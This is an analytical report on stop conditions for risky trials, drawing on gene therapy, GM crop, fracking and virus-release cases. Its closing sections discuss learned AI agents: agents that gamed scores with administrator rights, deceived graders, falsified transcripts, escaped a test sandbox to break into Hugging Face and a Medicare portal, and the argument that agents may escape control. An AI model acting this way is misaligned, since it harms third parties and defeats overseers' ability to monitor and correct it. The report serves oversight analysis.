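- laboratory tests of any genetic countermeasure, such as a second drive meant to replace the first

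These preparations shorten the time needed to detect a problem, decide and act, while isolation delays the point of no return. But they are voluntary commitments, and Long and colleagues leave the triggers to be worked out for each trial. A second drive is also a doubtful remedy until someone shows it can catch up with the first outside a cage.

The Wardang Island trial met many of these requirements 25 years before Long and colleagues published them. Laboratory work came first, sentinel rabbits gave early warning, and the authorities had agreed in advance how to respond on the mainland. But the site needed to be isolated from anything that could carry the virus, and it was isolated only from other rabbits. Five kilometres of water is a serious barrier to rabbits but a weak one to windblown flies, and researchers already knew that insects could spread the virus.

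At Preston New Road, Cuadrilla's preparation for trailing tremors, which occur after injection stops, consisted mainly of inspections and reports. Unless ground motion was severe, its plan required nothing that would lower the pressure underground. A phased approach could still have helped by requiring the company to wait after each injection until trailing tremors had died away. The waiting time would have to be based on data, some of which was already available from the tremors of 2018.

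### The King Salmon test

Another response is to ask, before approving an activity, whether monitoring can control it. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) considered this in *Sustain Our Sounds v King Salmon*, a case about new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds. Nitrogen from the farms could enrich the water, and the board that approved them had accepted that enough enrichment would be an ecological disaster. A campaign group argued that too little was known about the water for the board to approve the farms at all. The company proposed to start small, monitor the effects and adjust, an approach known as adaptive management.

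The court first required an adequate basis in evidence for expecting the approach to reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk. It then accepted, "at least in this case", four conditions that the board had identified:

- there will be good baseline information about the environment
- the permit provides for effective monitoring with appropriate indicators
- thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging
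- the effects can be remedied before they become irreversible

The last two state the timing requirement in legal language. The farms met them largely because water quality changes slowly and fish are easy to remove. The company could not install any structure until the local council had approved a baseline report. If monitoring showed too much enrichment, the company had to cut feed or, in serious cases, take fish out. At the Waitata farm, it could start with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. It could add at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, after at least three years at the existing level and only if the results met the standards. Reaching the 6,000-tonne ceiling would therefore take at least nine years. Monsanto's cotton area in Australia, by contrast, grows according to a schedule rather than monitoring results.

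The ruling is less demanding than the list of conditions suggests. The board never explicitly found that the effects were reversible, but the court treated that finding as implicit in the board's approval. The campaigners also doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work, but the court held that the board could lawfully assume they would be implemented properly. A regulator that borrows the test should ask for the estimated times in writing, because it is easy to accept a condition about reversibility in general terms.

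Applied with hindsight, the four conditions separate the two failures quite clearly.

| Condition | Wardang Island | Preston New Road |
|---|---|---|
| Good baseline information | Good on rabbits, poor on how far flies could carry the virus | Data from the first well, including tremors after pumping |
| Effective monitoring | Sentinel rabbits worked within days; the fly tests came late | Instruments detected very weak tremors |
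| Thresholds that act early enough | The July trigger worked; the September one came too late | Failed, because red lights excluded trailing events |
| Effects remediable before they are irreversible | Failed once the virus reached wild rabbits on the mainland | Partly met: people can repair houses, though nobody can undo a tremor |

Someone applying the test in 1995 could have seen the problem with the virus. Mexico had eradicated an outbreak that began with imported rabbit meat, and Cooke and Fenner attribute that success to the absence of wild European rabbits there. In Europe the virus had become firmly established once it reached wild rabbits, and Australia had hundreds of millions of them. The fourth condition could therefore hold on the island but not on the mainland, so the whole case for the trial depended on the virus never reaching the mainland.

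That might still have been acceptable. The court held that whether adaptive management is acceptable depends on how grave the harm would be as well as how likely it is. A small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule it out, while a larger risk of something milder may not. The virus attacked a pest that the government wanted to reduce, and extensive tests had found no danger to other species. Fracking at Preston New Road could also have passed the court's test with a better threshold, since its worst likely effects were local and its pumps could stay off.

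A low-threshold gene drive on a mainland would be much harder to approve under this test. Unless its developer can show that a countermeasure works faster than the drive spreads, the release fails the fourth condition on its first day, whatever threshold is set for the traps. The regulator would have to apply its stop condition to the cage trials, before any mosquitoes are released.

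## Who decides to stop, and who makes them

A regulator can estimate how long it takes to detect a failure and to clear a site. The time needed to decide to stop is harder to predict, because it depends on who must declare the stop condition met and what they lose by doing so. Someone else also needs the power to stop the trial if the operator (the party running it) carries on regardless.

### Four ways to declare a stop

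| Who or what ends the trial | What it knows | What it loses by stopping | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The most, and usually first | Money, results, reputation | The same day |
| An independent monitoring committee | Whatever data the operator sends | Very little | At its next meeting, or within days if someone calls it |
| A government inspector | What it sees on visits, reads in records or hears from others | Little money, but perhaps face, if its agency approved the trial | Hours after a warning, but months may pass between visits |
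| Automatic loss of permission | Only the event or document it depends on | Nothing | At once, if someone notices that the operator has carried on |

Oxitec's mosquito trial relied on the operator to check its own traps. This is cheap and fast, but it means the party with the most to lose also interprets the doubtful cases.

A monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who review a trial's data while it runs. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. The committee may have this information, so it can apply sequential boundaries to the actual comparison between treatment groups. It often only advises the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. In a letter to one sponsor, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that the sponsor had to ensure such a committee was in place to decide on the study's halting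 rules.

With automatic loss of permission, the operator may continue only while it meets some requirement. For example, approval to treat one group of patients may not cover the next group. This prevents anyone from delaying the stop, since no one has to order it.

### The trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a gene therapy for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia properly. They infused a disabled cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into an artery that supplies the liver. *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008) describes a trial of 18 adults in six groups, each given a higher dose than the last. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of the disease, was the second person to receive the highest dose. He died four days later, on 17 September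 1999, after a massive immune reaction to the virus.

FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), a letter to the trial's sponsor, James Wilson, quotes the protocol's two stopping rules. If two patients developed Grade II side effects, which the protocol classed as mild, the trial had to go on hold until the research team, the review boards of two hospitals and FDA all accepted an explanation. The trial also had to halt if a single patient developed a severe side effect, Grade III or higher, but this rule had no restart condition of its own.

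FDA listed five participants who had unexplained Grade III reactions, after which Wilson did not stop the trial. FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) reduced the list to two, both with raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage. It left out the cases of fever and low phosphate, probably because the protocol's table of stopping criteria covered them less clearly. FDA had therefore given two different counts of how often the trial should have stopped, the second more than two years after the death.

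The team had also revised the section containing the stopping rules in 1998 but did not submit the new version to FDA, which held Wilson to the old one. A stop condition barely binds an operator that can rewrite it. The AI company Anthropic's pledge to pause development, which it later withdrew, had the same weakness.

The hospitals' review boards were independent of the team, but they depended on its reports. In June 1998, one participant's liver enzymes rose to 5.5 and 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. Seven weeks later, Wilson told Penn's board in his annual report that there had been "no significant treatment-related or procedure-related toxicities". The table of side effects he submitted covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, so it omitted a Grade III enzyme rise that had developed by the fourth day. According to FDA, the board therefore had to rely on misleading information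 when it considered whether the team should stop raising the dose.

The boards were also understaffed. Penn's four boards had a staff of five in 1999, according to Wilson (2009) in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*. Steinbrook counts more than 3,900 research protocols at Penn the following spring, or nearly 800 per staff member.

FDA was better placed to intervene, but it did not stop the trial either. In its first letter to Wilson, FDA acknowledged that it had allowed him to enrol another participant after some Grade III reactions. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, Wilson's institute admitted sending full reports on two patients' reactions several months late, but said in its defence that FDA had had those reports for more than six months when it approved the final dose group in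 August 1999.

Permission to raise the dose in the trial lapsed, in effect, after each group, because the team was supposed to discuss that group's results with FDA before going higher. All four participants in the fourth group had Grade III reactions. According to FDA, the team sent a report on these reactions but raised the dose without the conversation and verbal permission that had preceded every earlier increase.

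Wilson and Penn had strong reasons to keep going. Wilson and his family held a 30% non-voting stake in Genovo, which had the right to market his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. Penn held 3.2%. Wilson has denied that money influenced any clinical decision, though he later concluded that nobody can convincingly rule out such influence and that competition for academic recognition also affects decisions. He also says that a quality-assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven trials, and that making decisions in team meetings may have left individuals feeling less accountable.

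It is uncertain whether a halt would have saved Gelsinger. None of the first 17 participants had a life-threatening reaction, and the FDA had let the trial continue after earlier Grade III cases, so it might have done so again. But a proper review could have led the team to stay below the highest dose, or to warn volunteers about the reactions in earlier groups.

FDA acted quickly once it began to investigate. Halim reports in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the agency's inspectors finished their work at Penn on 19 January 2000, and that two days later it suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials. Gelsinger had died four months earlier. The legal case ended in 2005 with civil settlements in which the researchers and their institutions admitted none of the government's allegations. Wilson has since written that a number of those allegations had merit.

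### Flowers in a New Zealand field

In 2007 New Zealand approved a field test, numbered GMF06001, of cabbage, broccoli, cauliflower and kale modified to resist caterpillars. The operator was Crop & Food Research, a state-owned institute. Its main duty was to prevent open flowers, which could spread the new genes by pollen. Staff had to kill any plant that began to bolt (send up a flowering stem) or move it indoors, but a single bolting plant did not end the trial.

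Inspectors from the agriculture ministry audited the trial four times between December 2007 and August 2008 and asked for no corrections. Stevens, Ashby and colleagues (2009) report in *Internal review of procedures in relation to HSNO Act approval controls* that by September the trial manager had cut down the remaining kale, leaving about 15 centimetres of stem and the roots in the ground. She had asked a colleague how farmers clear kale and understood that cutting was enough, but farmers also plough the field afterwards. She told the inspector that the harvest was complete.

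The kale grew back. The manager and her technician recorded side shoots in September and October, removed two budding tips on 17 October and noted closed buds on 5 December, but the manager did not tell her superiors or the ministry. They logged no visit between 10 November and 5 December, a 25-day gap during the Southern Hemisphere spring.

On 21 December, Steffan Browning of the Soil & Health Association, a campaign group, photographed what he said was a flowering stem. He phoned the ministry the next afternoon, and two inspectors reached the site within hours. They found regrowth but no modified plant in flower. They did not know that the manager had removed a stem with flower buds at midday. After a newspaper forwarded Browning's photographs, she examined the stem again on 23 December, found that one flower had opened, and reported it that night.

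The operator had all the necessary information but failed to recognise what it meant. The manager was short of time, and unlike Wilson she had no known financial stake. She was also both the trial's official operator and its adviser, so she was responsible for checking her own management of the field. The institute's containment manual referred to internal audits, but the reviewers found no evidence of any, and the officer named in the manual did not know he was responsible for them.

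The ministry's clean audits are weaker evidence of failed inspection than they seem, because the only confirmed flower opened more than four months after the last audit, too late for the inspectors to have seen it. But more than half of the 232 kale plants had already been cut by that audit, and the inspector did not ask what would happen to the stumps. In February 2009 the manager looked again at old photographs and found signs of possible earlier breaches, which the audits may have missed.

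Crop & Food Research had merged into a larger institute, Plant & Food Research, three weeks before the discovery. The new chief operating officer immediately suspended all the institute's field trials of modified plants. The reviewers recommended keeping the suspension until the institute had settled who was responsible for compliance, and asking the ministry to cancel the operator's approval. Staff dug up the remaining plants and ploughed the site in January.

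### Bentgrass in Oregon

The Scotts Company, an American lawn-care business, developed a creeping bentgrass that survives the herbicide glyphosate. A golf course could then spray its weeds without harming the grass (Doering, *Scotts to pay $500,000 fine over biotech bentgrass*). Bentgrass is perennial and spreads by light seed and windblown pollen.

In 2003 strong winds carried dried seed heads out of a grass trial in Jefferson County, Oregon. APHIS's *Noncompliance History*, a list of the agency's major cases, records an allegation that Scotts twice failed to report the accidental releases. The company settled in 2004, paid a penalty and began searching for and removing the escaped grass. According to the trade report *Scotts Fined $500,000*, government scientists found that pollen from the grass had also fertilised test plants about 13 miles downwind, the farthest they measured, and wild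 grass of another species nearly nine miles away.

A second settlement, in 2007, covered alleged failures in trials across 19 states between 1999 and 2005, including failure to keep the Oregon grass from persisting. Scotts agreed to pay $500,000 and to hold three public workshops on preventing and handling such incidents. The government called the penalty severe and the largest the law allowed in an announcement reproduced in SeedQuest's *USDA assesses The Scotts Company, LLC $500,000 civil penalty* (2007).

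The fine did not remove the escaped grass. The campaign group Beyond Pesticides reports that by 2010 the grass had crossed the Snake River from seed fields in Idaho and was growing in mats along most of the irrigation canals in Malheur County, Oregon. APHIS's *Record of Decision* describes the grass as rare in the environment but present in three counties. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a plant can be rare nationally and still be common in one county.

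The same decision ended federal regulation of the grass in January 2017, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts' and Monsanto's glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017). APHIS reasoned that the grass was unlikely to be a "plant pest", a legal category for organisms that injure or infect plants, so it had no legal basis to continue regulating it. The agency conceded that the grass may be harder to control along rivers and in some fields, but expected other herbicides and mowing or digging to work.

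Scotts had destroyed its commercial seed and signed a commitment not to sell the grass and to keep managing it in the three counties. But its permit duties ended while the grass it had let escape was still growing, so the remaining protection was the company's own promise. A permit could prevent this by requiring the operator to keep cleaning up until surveys find no more plants, even if the product's legal status changes.

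### A halt in Burkina Faso

In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, an international research consortium, to end its work with modified mosquitoes in the country. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, but the consortium saw them as a step towards ones that would.

The order appears to have been discretionary. Critics had objected to the project as a whole, and no trap count, test result or permit breach is publicly known to have prompted the suspension, so a fixed criterion probably played no part. A government can halt a trial very quickly this way, and it may have good reasons that no indicator measures, such as a loss of public consent. But researchers who don't know which observation ended their project cannot know what evidence would let them resume it. Written stop conditions would not have prevented the order, since they leave a government's other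 powers intact, but they could have given both sides an agreed record of whether the trial was going as planned.

### Separate monitors and written restarts

The Penn and New Zealand cases both suggest that someone other than the person running a trial should decide whether to stop it. Stevens and colleagues wanted the operator, manager and technical manager to be three different people. Wilson proposed letting people with a financial interest help design a clinical trial and interpret its results, but giving others authority over the trial itself. He warned that stricter exclusions could keep the people who know the technology best out of a trial.

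The Penn settlements used outside monitors as a sanction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and for three years he and two colleagues could do clinical research only under supervision. A special monitor had to check that Wilson passed on animal results that could affect patient safety, and had to report to the government twice a year.

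An independent monitor is not enough if the operator chooses what it sees, as Penn's review boards found. Laboratories should therefore send results to the monitor and the operator at the same time. The monitor also needs the power to halt the trial first and argue afterwards, because a committee that can only advise adds another delay.

A restart condition makes that power easier to use, because a pause with known terms for restarting is a smaller step than ending the project. After FDA suspended the Penn trials, a spokeswoman said they would resume once the institute proved it could run them with the "proper amount of oversight", without specifying how much that was. The New Zealand suspension had a clearer end point, but the institute there wrote it only after the breach. Someone other than the operator should also decide whether the condition has been met, because otherwise the operator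 could end a pause that someone else had imposed.

### Penalties, bonds and people who report

A fine deters a company from ignoring a stop condition only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company expects to gain by carrying on. If the gain is G and the chance of being caught is d, the fine must be larger than G / d. For example, if a halt would cost the company $2 million and the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million. At the same detection rate, the $500,000 maximum that Scotts paid would deter only breaches worth less than $125,000.

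Many penalties on APHIS's list are much smaller than that. The University of Hawaii paid $500 after 15 modified papaya plants grew for three to five months where they should not have, and Monsanto paid $2,500 after planting four field tests without telling the agency. These breaches may have done no harm, but fines this small would hardly affect a company's decision about a valuable trial.

The Penn settlements show that penalties can be much smaller than the financial stakes in a trial. Penn paid $517,496, more than five years after the death. In 2000 another company had agreed to buy Genovo for stock. Wilson's share of that stock was then worth about $13.5 million and Penn's about $1.4 million, though the price later collapsed. These stock values don't measure what anyone gained by ignoring the stopping rules, but a regulator that scales fines to gains still has to consider what a successful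 trial would have been worth, as well as the cost of a few weeks' delay.

Large fines also fail against a company that cannot pay. A bond deals with this by making the operator set aside money before the trial that the regulator can spend on cleaning up. APHIS obtained something similar from ProdiGene, a small company that grew maize containing pharmaceutical compounds. Maize left over from one of its trials had ended up among soybeans, which a grain elevator then mixed into 500,000 bushels. ProdiGene had to pay a $250,000 penalty, reimburse the government for destroying the soybeans, set up a $1 million trust fund and obey an outside auditor. The fund could pay for damage, but it evidently did not make the company careful, since inspectors later found stray maize flowering around a 2004 trial. Under a 2007 settlement, the company agreed never to apply for another permit.

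People who report a breach can make up for infrequent inspections. In August 2014 a seasonal worker told APHIS that heavy rain had washed modified soybeans out of Monsanto's trial fields in Minnesota. The agency inspected 41 sites, alleged violations at eight locations and collected $81,200. In an earlier case, field workers told Monsanto about maize growing on an old trial site, but the company neither acted promptly nor informed the agency. Workers therefore need a way to reach the regulator directly, and protection from dismissal if they use it.

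American law also rewards some insiders. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving public money and receive part of the money recovered. The U.S. Department of Justice settled two such suits by former employees of a university, though these concerned research billing, not safety. The act might not cover a privately funded field trial.

Keeping a trial's location secret protects it from vandals, but it also removes unpaid observers who could report problems. The New Zealand flower became known because a campaigner knew where the field was. Under the reviewers' draft checklist for future trials, locations would have been disclosed only in confidence, to neighbours and other selected groups.

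### When a penalty discourages looking

Harsh penalties may backfire, because a company that never looks for a failure has nothing to report. Suppose Scotts thinks there is a 20% chance that its grass has escaped. If it has, a survey would certainly find it, but without a survey, outsiders would find it only one time in ten. If the fine for a discovered escape is $1 million, Scotts can expect to pay $200,000 on average if it surveys and $20,000 if it doesn't. Raising the fine to $10 million increases the amount Scotts saves on average by not looking from $180,000 to $1.8 million.

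The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Companies disclosed at least four of the cases on APHIS's list, and inspectors found at least five. Some companies will evidently report even when penalties are mild, but the list cannot include escapes that nobody looked for. Gene therapy researchers reported poorly when enforcement was weak. After Gelsinger's death, a reminder of their duties from the authorities brought in nearly 700 reports of serious adverse events, only 39 of them on time.

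A regulator can reduce the problem by waiving the fine for escapes that a company finds and reports promptly. In the example, if the $1 million fine applies only to escapes that others discover, a survey saves the company an expected $20,000. But halting the work still costs money. If reporting an escape means losing $2 million of work, the fine has to reach $18 million before surveying becomes cheaper than not surveying, even if the survey is free.

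It is more practical to require the survey and penalise a company for missing it, because a missing survey is obvious on the day it is due, while hidden grass may take years to find. A company that gets its bond back only if nobody has found an escape has another reason not to search. Returning the bond once the company has completed every survey, and any clean-up they call for, gives it a reason to look. Someone independent should still repeat a random sample of the surveys, because a company can choose to search where it expects to find nothing.

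## Why failures of learned agents are hard to see

A company can survey for escaped bentgrass because everyone agrees what counts as an escape. Inspectors have no comparable description of failure for a learned agent. This is an AI system that acts through tools or in an environment, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules its makers wrote. It may search the web, write and run programs or fill in forms, often for hours without anyone watching.

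### Conduct without a specification

An ordinary tax program follows instructions that programmers wrote to match a specification. If it applies a 25% rate where the specification gives 20%, the program is wrong, and a programmer can find the faulty line.

The developer of a learned agent sets tasks and a method for scoring the results, but doesn't specify the conduct that earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. Nobody can reliably read from these numbers what the agent will do in a new situation. Developers add written rules, such as instructions at the start of a task, but these can't cover everything that an agent with access to a computer might try.

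OpenAI's technical report on a break-in by its agents in July 2026 gives an example from training. An agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights over the machine, used them to change the time and received a positive score. It had followed the instruction exactly, but it had also taken control of parts of the computer that OpenAI never meant it to touch. Because the score was positive, training could make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage in July.

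### Defining, provoking and noticing a failure

A regulator drafting a stop condition has trouble defining failure without a full specification. OpenAI admits that cheating is hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts in training, because a hidden shortcut is often what a user wants. Most of the cheating it found was looking up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. A manager might praise an employee for this, even though a student would fail an exam for it.

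Even a well-defined failure may be hard to provoke in a test. Oxitec and EPA knew that tetracycline could keep modified females alive, so they knew which waters to worry about. Nobody has a list of the conditions that make an agent misbehave. OpenAI's experience with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, shows how much the conditions matter. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the July incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A careful tester who had removed the impossible tasks beforehand would have seen much less of this behaviour.

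How often an agent fails also depends on the software and instructions around the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99% when it ran with the set-up from one of OpenAI's products. Suppose an agent does this in one research run in 100, and a 99% reduction brings that to one product run in 10,000. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher rate takes about 300 runs without a break-in, while ruling out the lower rate takes about 30,000.

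A failure in use may also go unnoticed because nobody reads the record of it, or because it looks like ordinary activity to anyone who does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a later review by OpenAI covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A monitor that wrongly flagged only one in a million harmless runs would raise 1,000 false alarms for every billion of them.

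### An argument against relying on tests

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that provoking the failure is more than a practical problem. Their article in *Science*, whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, concerns long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The argument has four premises:

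1. A planning agent does better at its goal if nobody can interrupt it or withhold its reward, so it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control when it gets the opportunity.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can tell whether an opportunity is real or part of a test.
3. If the opportunity isn't real, the agent does best by behaving well, so a good result reveals little about what it would do later.
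4. If the opportunity is real, the test can cause the loss of control that it was meant to rule out.

So no test of such an agent is both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Low-threshold gene drives are similar in that the important decision comes before the first release.

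Each premise is open to dispute. An incentive to escape control doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it, because training may produce an agent that cares only about the task in front of it, or one that has learned to accept interruption. OpenAI's agents in July partly fit this objection. They tried to deceive the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. But they also broke through several layers of security just to do better in a test. The argument requires only that some agents have the incentive, and those may be the ones that companies most want to build, because developers have commercial reasons to train for persistence and planning.

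If agents can recognise tests, testers can respond by making the tests more realistic, though they don't have to be perfect imitations. Suppose an agent thinks there is a chance q that an apparent opportunity to misbehave is a test, gains G by seizing a real one and loses L if it is caught in a test. Seizing the opportunity is worthwhile only if (1 − q)G > qL. If L is nine times G, q must be below 10%. When q is higher than that, an agent that can't distinguish tests from real opportunities will behave well in both. This safeguard weakens as agents get better at recognising tests, and it doesn't work on an agent that has little to lose.

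The premise that good behaviour in a test reveals little holds best for a very capable agent that plans far ahead. Weaker agents may give themselves away, and testers can examine an agent's written reasoning or its internal numbers. The July agents knew they were being tested and misbehaved anyway. That is only limited comfort, because they broke rules to pass the test, whereas Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that obeys the rules to pass.

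The last premise overlooks opportunities that are real but small. A tester could leave a minor system unprotected, where the worst outcome is an afternoon of repairs, and see whether the agent takes it over. This works if agents that would seize a large opportunity also seize small ones, but a patient planner might not. The tester must also know how small the opportunity is. In July, OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents a route to the internet. This revealed a lot about their behaviour, but it harmed another company's systems.

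The argument seems to deserve more weight for future agents than for present ones. Its conclusion also depends on the words "sufficiently capable", so a regulator enforcing it would have to measure capability and know how well agents can recognise a test.

### Recognised tests and written reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed "substantial situational awareness", along with reasoning about the test environment (METR, 2026). METR gave no figure for how often this happened, so the finding is evidence that current models can recognise a test, but not of how reliably they do so.

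The agents in the July incident also wrote at length about how an automated scorer would judge them. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check. An agent can therefore correctly identify that it is being tested and still be wrong about how the test works.

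Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This was still useful evidence in the July records. OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the graders. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models against their chain of thought, since a model penalised for what it writes may learn to conceal its intentions.

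The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by one copy of a model to get another to conceal evidence of misconduct. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read a separate copy. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell from the 7% whether records or written reasoning have become less reliable, but it is reason enough for a permit to require a log that the agent cannot alter.

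METR took some comfort from how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were to see, because OpenAI would probably have noticed worse ones too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection.

A clean test result can make it more likely that a model is hiding its faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides its faults. A model that hides them shows no faults in a test 95% of the time, while a model that has faults but doesn't hide them shows none 60% of the time. A clean test then raises the chance that the model is hiding faults from 10% to about 15%. A stop condition based on the number of visible faults would let this model continue.

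### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Measuring capability instead of conduct doesn't avoid the problem. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the company's flagship, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

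| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a company had promised to halt development at a time horizon of 24 hours, two of the three treatments would have triggered the halt. The confidence intervals don't settle whether to halt either, because both include 24 hours. The upper end of the wider interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

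METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for estimating what a model can do within the rules. But a regulator worried about dangerous abilities may want to know what the model can do when it breaks them. A model that breaks into the test to find the answer hasn't shown the skill the task measures, but it has shown another skill that may matter more. The standard estimate also depends on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as success and raises the estimate.

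Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so the result on one of them changes the success rate for that group by 20 percentage points. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI, and judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also believed that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Both conclusions may well be right, but they are expert judgements, and the measurement meant to inform them had failed. METR adds that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

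A company that uses such a measure as an indicator should therefore decide before the test how to score cheating, because once it has the results, it will know which scoring would let it continue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while taking the ExploitGym test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

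| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in the software store | No response reported |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
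| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
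| 20 July | – | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. It used AI to sort through its security signals, which together revealed the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried to use for analysing the attack refused to process the attackers' commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This made the analysis harder, and the company used a model that it could run on its own computers instead.

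OpenAI discovered its part in the July attack on Hugging Face because its agents went on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. Two days later, an alert led staff to investigate the separate attack on OpenAI, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

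Several safeguards were missing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without the automatic review in which a second model checks risky actions. OpenAI did monitor written reasoning, but it had concentrated that monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like these.

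According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident and does not report the monitor's false-alarm rate.

A better monitor also wouldn't have been enough by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert, found its cause and let the test continue. In early July, the managers responsible for incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board, although the June responders had already identified it. OpenAI has since reversed the default and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't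 establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The restart on 7 July resembles the one on Wardang Island, where researchers resumed in winter after dealing with the cause they suspected. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found in the store, but the agents reached the internet through another flaw within about a day. A useful restart condition would have had to cover the agents' behaviour, for example by requiring a trial period with no attempts to leave the test environment.

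The scale of the incident became clear only afterwards. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, used about $400,000 of AI services and relied heavily on AI readers that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact information that wasn't public. Even with this evidence, accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas the investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

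### Twelve weeks to report a breach

While reviewing old runs after the July incident, OpenAI found that another agent had broken into an Australian government website. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. On 18 June, or early on the 19th in Australia, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had also read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file, but said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

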